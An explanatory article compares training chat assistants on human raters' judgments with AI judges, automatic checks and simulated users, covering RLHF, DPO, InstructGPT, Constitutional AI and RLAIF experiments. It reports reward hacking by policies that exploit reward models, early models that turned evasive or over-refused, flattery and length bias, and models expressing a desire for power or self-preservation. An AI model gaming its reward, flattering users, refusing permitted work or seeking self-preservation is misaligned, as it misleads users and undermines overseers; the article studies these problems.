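# Human feedback and autonomous training of conversational AI compared

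## What is being compared, and what each side claims

A conversational AI, or chat assistant, is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Much of these programs' manner and skill comes from a stage of training in which they write replies and receive a score for each one. The score can come from people, such as contractors who compare replies or users whose reactions show whether a reply worked. It can also come from machines, such as a second AI model that grades replies or software that checks answers. Researchers and companies disagree about which source of scores produces assistants that serve their users better. Most real systems use both, which makes the disagreement harder to define.

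### From text predictor to assistant

Every chat assistant is built on a language model. *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's course on the subject defines this as a model that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

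Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant in three stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (internal numbers, of which a modern model has billions or even trillions) to improve its predictions of the next token. The resulting model knows a great deal but makes a poor assistant. It may well continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

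The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to answer. It uses the same procedure on a much smaller set of example conversations, in which a person or another model has written the kind of reply the developers want.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes its own replies, with none supplied to copy. Something outside the model gives each reply a numerical score, called the *reward*, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable and low-scoring kinds less so. The model in training is called the *policy*, a term for a rule that gives each possible reply a probability.

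People could in principle score every reply, but a training run produces far too many, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to do the scoring. They collect many *preference pairs* from human raters, each consisting of two replies to the same prompt and a label marking the better one, and train the reward model to predict which reply people would prefer. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the labels come from an *AI judge*, a language model that developers ask to score replies or choose between them, the method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. An AI judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Developers can also use a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by testing whether the answer to a sum matches the known answer or whether a piece of code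 runs correctly.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. A hired rater would read two drafts and pick one. An AI judge would mark each draft against a rubric, which might include a clear request and a civil tone. An automatic check could do little more than count the words. The tenant might send the draft as it stands or write back "less angry, please". Either reaction is organic feedback, which is anything users say or do in ordinary use that shows whether a reply worked. The developers could also replace the tenant with a user simulator, another model that plays her part, and score the whole exchange.

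### Where people come in

None of these arrangements is free of people, and none leaves everything to them. People can write the prompts that the model practises on. They can write the criteria for a good reply, judge the replies, talk to the model during training, or test the finished product. The common ways of training differ in which of these jobs they leave to people:

| Way of training | Writing the prompts | Writing the criteria | Judging replies | Talking to the model | Testing the result |
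|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | People: staff, contractors, customers | People write guidelines for the raters | People judge a sample; a reward model covers the rest | Raters, in some projects | People and AI judges |
| AI judge | People or a model | People write the rubric, sometimes with a model's help | A model | Nobody, as a rule | People and AI judges |
| Automatic checks | People or a model, with answers or tests attached | People write the checking program | A program | Nobody, as a rule | Mostly programs |
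| Real users | Users, in the course of their own business | Developers decide which reactions count | Users, though a model may interpret their reactions | Users | Users and developers |
| Simulated users | A model, often from human examples | People write the simulated user's goals and the scoring | A model or a program | A model | Simulated users, sometimes people |

The most workable definition of "autonomous" training is training in which no person judges individual replies, though people may have written the rules, the checks or the starting data. Training with AI judges, automatic checks or simulated users therefore counts as autonomous, but human involvement is a matter of degree. A company that writes a forty-page rubric for an AI judge has arguably put more human thought into its reward than one that pays people to choose the better of two replies.

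Real products combine the two approaches. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data generated by a model). Its system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical document that accompanies the model, also has a section on crowd workers.

### The case for human feedback

*The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, is a good recent statement of the human-centred position. The company develops models and sells a tool for customising them, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is serious and much older than the company. It draws on Michael Polanyi, who wrote in the 1960s about tacit knowledge, the know-how people can't fully put into words, and on Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread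 among the people who do the work. On this view, central planning fails because no planner, however clever, has that knowledge.

Thinking Machines Lab gives the examples of a chef who works out a new recipe and a shopkeeper who rearranges the items and prices on display. Both pursue many intertwined goals that an outsider would struggle to list. Their know-how changes as they work, and the shop down the road does things differently. The company complains that most AI in use today is made in a handful of places and then frozen. Such a model is in the same position as the planner, and making it more intelligent won't change that.

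The essay concedes that chess and mathematics don't need human participation. The strongest chess engines learn purely by playing themselves, and frontier models are solving long-standing mathematical problems on their own. Thinking Machines Lab gives two reasons. The goal is fixed and someone can state it exactly (win the game, prove the theorem), and there is no hidden knowledge, since the rules are universal and the whole board is in view.

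We can test any request to a chat assistant against those two conditions. "Is this proof valid?" meets both. The boiler letter meets them at most partly. Software could check the date and perhaps the law on repairs, but only the tenant knows that the landlord is her uncle. Most everyday requests are probably more like the letter than the proof, though this is a guess, and the share of checkable work rises as people use assistants for programming.

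The argument from local knowledge has two difficulties. The first is that AI may be able to absorb knowledge that planners could not. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* takes Hayek's side, but it cites several people who hold this view, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, who point to AI's ability to codify tacit knowledge. The second is that a contractor who compares two replies on a screen has never worked in the shop or met the uncle. If knowledge is local, hired raters' judgments lack it almost as much as an AI judge's do, so Hayek's argument supports learning from the person doing the work much more than it supports RLHF in its usual form.

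Anna Rogers (2026) argues in a set of lecture slides that model-written examples can teach a model the form of a task, such as what a summary looks like, but that the facts in the summary and the patterns of the language have to keep coming from people. She says games are a misleading analogy because the game itself supplies the information. Her subject is training text more than reward, but her argument also applies to any autonomous method that uses one model as another's source for what people know or how they talk.

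Supporters of human feedback also point out that people can say which of two condolence letters is better, although no program can check such a letter. This is an advantage over automatic checks, but an AI judge can also compare the letters, and how well it does so is an open question. Supporters also expect human feedback to produce replies that users prefer. This is almost guaranteed, because the reward is a prediction of what people prefer. But people also like flattery, so they may not prefer those replies for good reasons.

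Another argument concerns control. Thinking Machines Lab holds that people should decide what AI does, and that setting goals is a continuous process of feedback and correction. The company thinks machines should do alone whatever they can do reliably alone. But it regards "a small text box and a long wait" as too narrow a channel for human judgment, and is building models that people can interrupt and correct as they work. It is less clear that this kind of control requires people to judge replies. Someone who writes the rubric for an AI judge also sets goals, and does so more explicitly than a rater, but doesn't get the chance to notice, on reading an actual reply, that the rubric specified the wrong thing.

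### The case for learning without raters

The plainest arguments for machine-made rewards concern scale, cost and consistency. A program can grade replies all night. It costs little per reply, where a doctor or a lawyer who rates answers costs a good deal, and a fixed check gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, which two raters often don't. (Consistency has a price: a check with a mistake in it makes the same mistake a million times, and training will find it.)

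The more ambitious argument is that human judgment limits what a model can become. Silver and Sutton (2025) make it most forcefully in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the field of reinforcement learning. Their first argument is that in mathematics, coding and science, the human data that could still improve a strong model has run out or soon will. They write that a fixed method of generating synthetic data won't help for long, because a model that keeps improving will outgrow it. Experience, the data a model produces by acting and seeing what happens, grows with the model.

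In RLHF, an expert judges whether a reply is good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement", and they think it usually limits performance because a model can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose using a grounded reward instead, which comes from the consequences of the model's actions. For example, a health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels, and a language tutor's might be the pupil's exam results.

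Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence for their argument in mathematics, but Thinking Machines Lab already concedes the argument there. Silver and Sutton describe the health assistant and the tutor only in outline and report no experiments on either.

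People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so a model that learns from their judgments can become a better writer than they are. It stops improving when they can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. This happens early with a long proof or a large program. The limit may hardly matter for a letter to a landlord, since the tenant and her uncle are the people the letter has to satisfy.

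Silver and Sutton's proposal still involves people in training. They note in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience, and its experience includes humans. If a user tries a recipe and reports whether the cake was tasty, that counts as a grounded reward, while an expert's opinion of the recipe doesn't. They also suggest a reward function that selects signals relevant to the user's goal, such as "improve my fitness". The user's reported satisfaction would correct this selection over time, so a little human data would steer a lot of autonomous learning.

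Silver and Sutton care about the difference between judging a reply in advance and learning how it turned out. They favour the second, which includes feedback from real users. This puts them surprisingly close to Thinking Machines Lab, which also wants models to keep learning from the people who use them. The two differ in how much they trust measurement. Silver and Sutton list profit, sales, visits and likes among the possible rewards, and a model could raise any of these without doing the user much good. They accept that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They respond that people can correct a bad reward when they see trouble coming, but add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

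Sutton's later interviews divide the autonomous camp further, over synthetic data. In August 2026 he and his co-founder Khurram Javed called it "a big mistake" on an investor's podcast about their new company, Oak Lab, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix…* explains that the world is always larger than any model of it, so every simulator leaves most of it out. Somebody also has to choose which synthetic data to make, which reintroduces human judgment. The article also quotes an objection about modeling people: "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds."

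That last remark matters a great deal for conversation, because a simulated user is synthetic data about another person's mind, and an AI judge that predicts what people would prefer is similar. Two of the main autonomous methods therefore face an objection from the best-known advocate of autonomous learning. The objection isn't decisive. The Next Web points out that Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens. Models have been found to degrade when they train on their own output, but Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, not when the two accumulate together. These results concern training text, however, and whether a model can stand in for a user is a separate question that experiments can settle.

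Sutton also doubts the foundation of today's assistants. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people and have no goal, so nothing defines the right thing to say in ordinary conversation, and whatever the user says next leaves the model unchanged. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, good enough to get some answers right, and that reinforcement learning needs those occasional successes to build on. Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle, but said that in practice researchers get locked into it. Silver has acted on a similar view. His new laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to skip pretraining entirely, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investors. Patel's description fits the assistants people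 use now, which start from human text, and the argument over them is about the training that follows.

### What would count as better

Much of the dispute persists because "better" can mean several things. It can mean that users prefer a reply, that the reply is accurate, that it is safe in the sense of not helping anyone do harm, that it leaves the user better off a month later, or that it was cheap to train for. A tenant with a broken boiler may love a furious letter to her landlord that gets the law right, and then lose her lease over it. A rater would have scored the letter the day she asked for it, before anyone knew the outcome. The reward that Silver and Sutton would want, a working boiler and a landlord still on speaking terms with her, takes weeks to arrive, so a developer who can't wait will use a quicker proxy.

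With those meanings kept apart, the two sides' claims become specific enough to test:

1. Feedback from the people doing the work contains knowledge that rubrics and simulators lack. If so, a model trained on it should do better at that work, by a measure other than the users' approval.
2. Where no program can check the answer, human judges give a better reward than AI judges. This fails if models trained on either turn out equally good.
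3. Replies that people prefer are also more accurate and more useful to them. Flattery is the obvious way for this to go wrong.
4. People who judge replies keep a firmer hold on a model's goals than people who only write its criteria.
5. Machine-made rewards save money without a loss of quality that users would notice.
6. The consistency of a machine's verdicts is worth more than the errors it repeats.
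7. Human judgment puts a ceiling on conversation, as it does on mathematics. For this one, a model would have to give advice that raters mark down and that later proves to have been right.

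## Training on the judgments of hired raters

In RLHF as most developers first practised it, paid raters choose between replies from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. The developers fit a reward model to those choices and train the policy against it, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. They can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's replies and repeat the process.

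Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that judging replies is much easier than writing them. A comparison is useful even when both replies are poor, because the preferred reply only has to be less wrong than the other.

### From choices to a score

A rater who picks draft A of the boiler letter over draft B has put the drafts in order but hasn't scored them. The reward model has to give each draft a number, and the usual way to connect numbers with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

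P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1.0, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. If it is higher by 2.0, the chance is 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own, and adding the same amount to both drafts' rewards leaves the prediction unchanged.

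The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. During training, an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen draft 73% and 1.31 if it gave that draft 27%, and the algorithm changes the parameters more in the second case. The formula assumes that one underlying reward exists and that raters depart from it by chance.

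### Raising the score without drifting

The reward model is reliable only on replies that resemble the ones raters compared. A policy that trains against it freely will wander off into text that scores well for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Developers estimate it by taking replies that the policy writes, computing the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, and averaging the results. The average is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The developers also choose β, which sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence.

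This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Suppose a reply starts with a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while every other reply earns 0. With β at 1, its probability rises to 2.7%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and the reply's probability rises to more than 99%. The formula also means that RLHF reweights replies the model could already have written. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero, although a language model gives nearly any text some tiny chance.

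Nobody can calculate Z directly, because that would mean summing over every possible reply. Developers instead approach the solution in small steps, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This algorithm samples replies from the policy, collects their rewards and adjusts their probabilities slightly in response.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a shortcut now known as DPO. They solved the formula for the reward, so that a reply's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two replies to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The policy's own probabilities then predict the rater's choice, and the policy can be trained directly on the preference pairs. Training makes each chosen reply more likely relative to the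 rejected one, with the largest changes where the policy has the order wrong. In theory DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model, and the policy needn't write any replies during training. It still needs labelled preference pairs, and leaves open who should label them. DPO matched or beat PPO in the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, still used reinforcement learning, because earlier work on similar data had found it substantially better than DPO.

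### The founding experiments

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried the method at OpenAI on one narrow task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts. Their starting model had learned from summaries written by the posters themselves. Raters then compared pairs of summaries, and the team released about 65,000 of these comparisons. After training on the raters' judgments, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that raters preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only supervised training, the figure was 43%. At 6.7 billion parameters, summary length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

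Stiennon and colleagues also showed why the KL penalty is needed by training a series of policies to optimize an early reward model more and more strongly. Raters liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

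*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended training on human judgments from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example replies for a set of some 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt in a set of 33,000. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. The policy then trained on 31,000 customer prompts, with only the reward model scoring its replies.

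Raters preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's replies contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, which largely explains why the method spread.

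Anthropic's experiment on conversation came a month later. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to have its biggest advantage where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model about any topic and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse one. The data from these sessions showed the model what to avoid but not how to answer a dangerous request well, and early versions recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure.

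For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly and had crowdworkers compare the new policy's replies. A reward model is weakest on replies better than any it has seen, and these updates gave it comparisons of such replies. To test whether the fresher data improved the policy, the team trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model, while the other came in equal parts from the original model, from replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of a batch, and from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. A language model, rather than people, wrote 369,000 of the roughly 506,000 prompts used to train the policies.

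### What the experiments compared

All of these studies compared human feedback with little or no feedback. Stiennon and colleagues compared their policies with supervised models, Ouyang and colleagues with GPT-3 and versions of it trained on example answers, and Bai and colleagues with a model that had no preference training and one trained with RLHF on older data. Their results are good evidence that a reward learned from judgments improves an assistant a great deal. But because none of them trained a rival policy on an equal number of judgments from a machine, they don't show whether the judgments have to come from people.

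The nearest thing to an exception is ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising ROUGE gave worse summaries than optimising their reward model. But ROUGE was a weak baseline, because when comparing the better summaries it agreed with raters only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The team also couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of human-written examples, so it is unclear whether those thousands of hours were better spent on judging summaries than on writing them. These choices were reasonable when good AI judges hardly existed, but they mean that InstructGPT does not prove human raters are indispensable.

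The win rates also come from the same kind of people who supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues brought in new raters who had produced none of that data, and they preferred InstructGPT by about the same margin, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 particular contractors. But the new raters came from the same vendors and did the same job. The drop in made-up information is better evidence that users gained something besides replies that raters like.

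### How much the raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If every pair had one better reply and every rater spotted it equally often, each rater would have been right about 84% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs, above the usual range of 60–75%.

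Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in taste, but raters also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but if people contradict their own earlier choices about as often as they contradict each other, a lot of the disagreement between raters is probably noise.

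Noise of this kind raises costs more than it lowers quality. A reward model fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons averages much of it out. InstructGPT's reward model predicted its raters' choices 72% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Consistent errors in one direction are far more harmful, because the reward model learns them as readily as anything else and the policy then learns to exploit them.

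Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a preference, and that the inconsistency runs in one direction. They examined two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. One rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. In the first dataset, PRISM, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the near-identical pairs they rated. Across all raters, the rate was much lower, at 136 of 683 pairs, presumably because raters with only a few such pairs pull the median up. Intuitive comparisons of clearly different drafts should be more consistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, because a greeting gives raters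 little to judge and a score out of 100 is harder to repeat than a choice between two replies.

Their result on harm is more troubling. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, the less consistent raters scored content about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will almost inevitably be consistent. It is not yet known whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

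### Length, confidence and expertise

Raters often favor longer responses, and a reward model trained on their judgments can favor length even more. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

A confident tone is worse, because it makes mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers who hadn't seen that instruction to mark errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in the assertive replies. They also thought the cautious replies contained more factual errors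 than ordinary ones, though the researchers found fewer. The crowdworkers were attentive, passing the attention checks over 97% of the time in the main rating exercise. When a separate group scored overall quality, a factual error lowered a reply's score much less than a refusal to answer did.

The same weakness showed up at Anthropic. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although Bai and colleagues had told them that lying isn't helpful. In a test the researchers wrote by hand, the reward model strongly preferred a fluent account of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors over an honest "I don't know".

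Raters can check a dead link in seconds, but they may miss errors in a specialist subject if they have no training in it. Specialists who reviewed answers about scholarly papers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found wrong statements that were plausible enough to mislead a non-expert. The problem also occurs outside technical subjects. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers on replies to people in distress. In 48% of the conversations where the experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding, a disagreement that never occurred between two experts.

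### Hiring experts

NVIDIA has published the results of a large effort to hire raters who know the subject. Wang and colleagues collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and code raters needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair. Agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the team calculated this after keeping only the three closest judgments on each pair and discarding pairs where even those differed widely. The score therefore reflects this filtering as well as the raters' agreement.

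The expert judgments do seem to be more useful per comparison. A reward model trained on only the 4,918 science comparisons scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can tell correct replies from subtly wrong ones, while one trained on 18,638 general comparisons scored 77.1%. On a second test, JudgeBench, the model trained on general comparisons was slightly ahead, 69.7% to 68.9%. The expert comparisons therefore produced roughly the same results with about a quarter as much data, but the prompts also differed, so the raters' expertise may not be the only reason.

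Expert raters didn't make up for bad criteria. The reward model trained only on the software engineers' comparisons got 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was their instructions, which told raters to consider comments and coding style, while the test counts only correctness. The preference for length also remained. The new reward model for English picked a short correct reply over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports that raters with careful guidance mentioned style in only 5.9% of their written reasons, though people don't always know what influences them.

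Collecting this data is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Teams discard much of the early material, and a team without a working training pipeline can waste the rest. Many newcomers skip human data for this reason. A cheaper compromise is for people to guide and check a model's labeling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels made this way matched a trusted set of human labels better than labels made by a model alone or by people alone.

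### Judging somebody else's request

Even highly educated raters can't know facts that the prompt leaves out, such as that a landlord is the tenant's uncle. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone and couldn't see where the reply would be used.

Recent studies suggest that raters find it hard to guess what a user would prefer. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read 175 pairs of conversations and judged which one in each pair the user would find more satisfying. They gave the same answer for 47% of the pairs, or 65% of those that neither called a tie. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that raters agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts and 40% on versions adapted to a particular user. The second figure is uncertain by 43 points either way, so it is weak evidence at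 most, but the raters' comments also suggested that the adapted versions were harder to judge, because raters had to keep track of more requirements and take the side of someone whose preferences they might not share.

Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages. This makes them more like real users, though a crowdworker who invents a request for the job doesn't need the answer. People who judge answers to their own questions may also favor the ones that agree with them. Lambert presents this as an open question and credits it to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Having someone else judge the replies might prevent this, but it makes long conversations impractical to collect, because the judge has to choose a reply before the crowdworker can write the next message.

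## Replacing the rater with an AI judge

In RLAIF, an AI judge instead of a hired rater picks the better of two replies, and the rest of the procedure hardly changes. Anthropic tried this in 2022, partly because its crowdworkers had favored evasive replies to harmful requests, which taught an earlier model to be evasive. After one objectionable question, that model could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

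### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harm with 16 written principles, called a constitution, but kept the human labels for helpfulness.

The process starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it will answer nearly anything. The researchers give it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it answers that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea. The model goes through this cycle four times for each prompt, with a principle drawn at random each time. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised replies,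 mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it also learns to be useful.

Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised their replies without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step mainly because it makes the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate language model then reads the conversation, both replies and one of the principles. Under one principle, this judge picks the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge answers A or B, but the label records the probability it gives to each, so a pair can be labelled 70% to 30%. The team collected 182,831 of these comparisons, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a reward model on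 the mixture. The remaining steps were the same as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favored the AI judge, because the human labels were collected when Anthropic simply asked for the less harmful reply, which rewarded evasion. The crowdworkers who tested the finished models had new instructions to prefer replies in which the model explained its objections. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can correct a bad criterion by rewriting a few sentences, where RLHF might need tens of thousands of new labels. It is much weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than people would under the same instructions.

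The policy also learned to exploit the new reward. With too much training it became harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and found that using all 16 made the reward model more robust. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing between replies, it gave one a probability of nearly 100%, and the policy learned to write more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

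Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". It also reports that written principles stopped models from expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, a subtle problem that human feedback doesn't automatically remove. Any list of principles raises the question of who should write it.

### The direct comparison

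Constitutional AI mixed human and machine labels, so it couldn't show how either would do alone. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared the two on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took pairs of replies, with their human labels, from the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments described earlier. For each task they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on an AI judge's labels for the same pairs, then trained a policy against each. All the policies started from the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the judge was the largest.

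In the method the team calls canonical RLAIF, a reward model learns from the judge's labels, and the policy then trains against the reward model. To label a pair, the judge reads instructions, the text and two candidate replies. In the best version for summaries, it first writes a short explanation of which reply is better. The program then records the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as its next token. It repeats the question with the replies in the opposite order and averages the two results.

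People did the final evaluation. They ranked the summaries and the helpful replies without ties, and marked each reply in the third task as harmful or harmless. Three people assessed each item, giving about 18,000 ratings, and they agreed reasonably well. The table shows how often they preferred one policy to another, with estimates in brackets for replies of equal length. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

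| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF is statistically significant. For both methods, much of the gain on summaries came from length. On harmless dialogue, the evaluators rated 88% of RLAIF's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. This gap is hard to interpret because a useless reply can be harmless, and the human labels came from the Anthropic data that had rewarded evasion, so some of the difference may again come from the raters' instructions.

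The AI labels matched the human ones only moderately well. The judge agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, but only 69% of helpful pairs and 72% of harmless ones. On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. Yet people liked the two policies equally. This may be partly because, as the last section showed, much of what raters say about individual pairs is noise, and predicting that noise does little to improve a reward model.

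Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, in which the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and there is no reward model. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. For example, a judge that gives probabilities of 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8 produces a score of 7.1. This method avoids relying on a reward model that becomes less reliable as the policy changes. With a small judge, people preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to canonical RLAIF's 60% of the time. Later work such as *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also uses an AI judge's scores directly as the reward.

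The estimated cost was 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and assumes the judge runs twice per label, each time reading about 830 tokens and writing 61. The human estimate uses the list price of Google's own annotation service for reading 304 words. At those rates, labelling all 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $5,500 with the judge and $62,000 with people. Neither figure includes setting up the labelling or training the annotators, and experts would cost more. Direct RLAIF would have a different cost, because the judge has to read every reply the policy writes in training.

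These results count against the claim that human judges give a better reward wherever no program can check the answer. But the policies were small and are now old, and the summaries averaged only about 160 characters. The human labels came from ordinary raters, and Lee and colleagues say that trained experts should remain the standard in medicine and law. The judge had also learned from human text and from examples of how to follow instructions, so its standard for a good summary came largely from people. The experiment shows that developers may not need new human labels for each task, but it doesn't show that an assistant could do without human judgments altogether.

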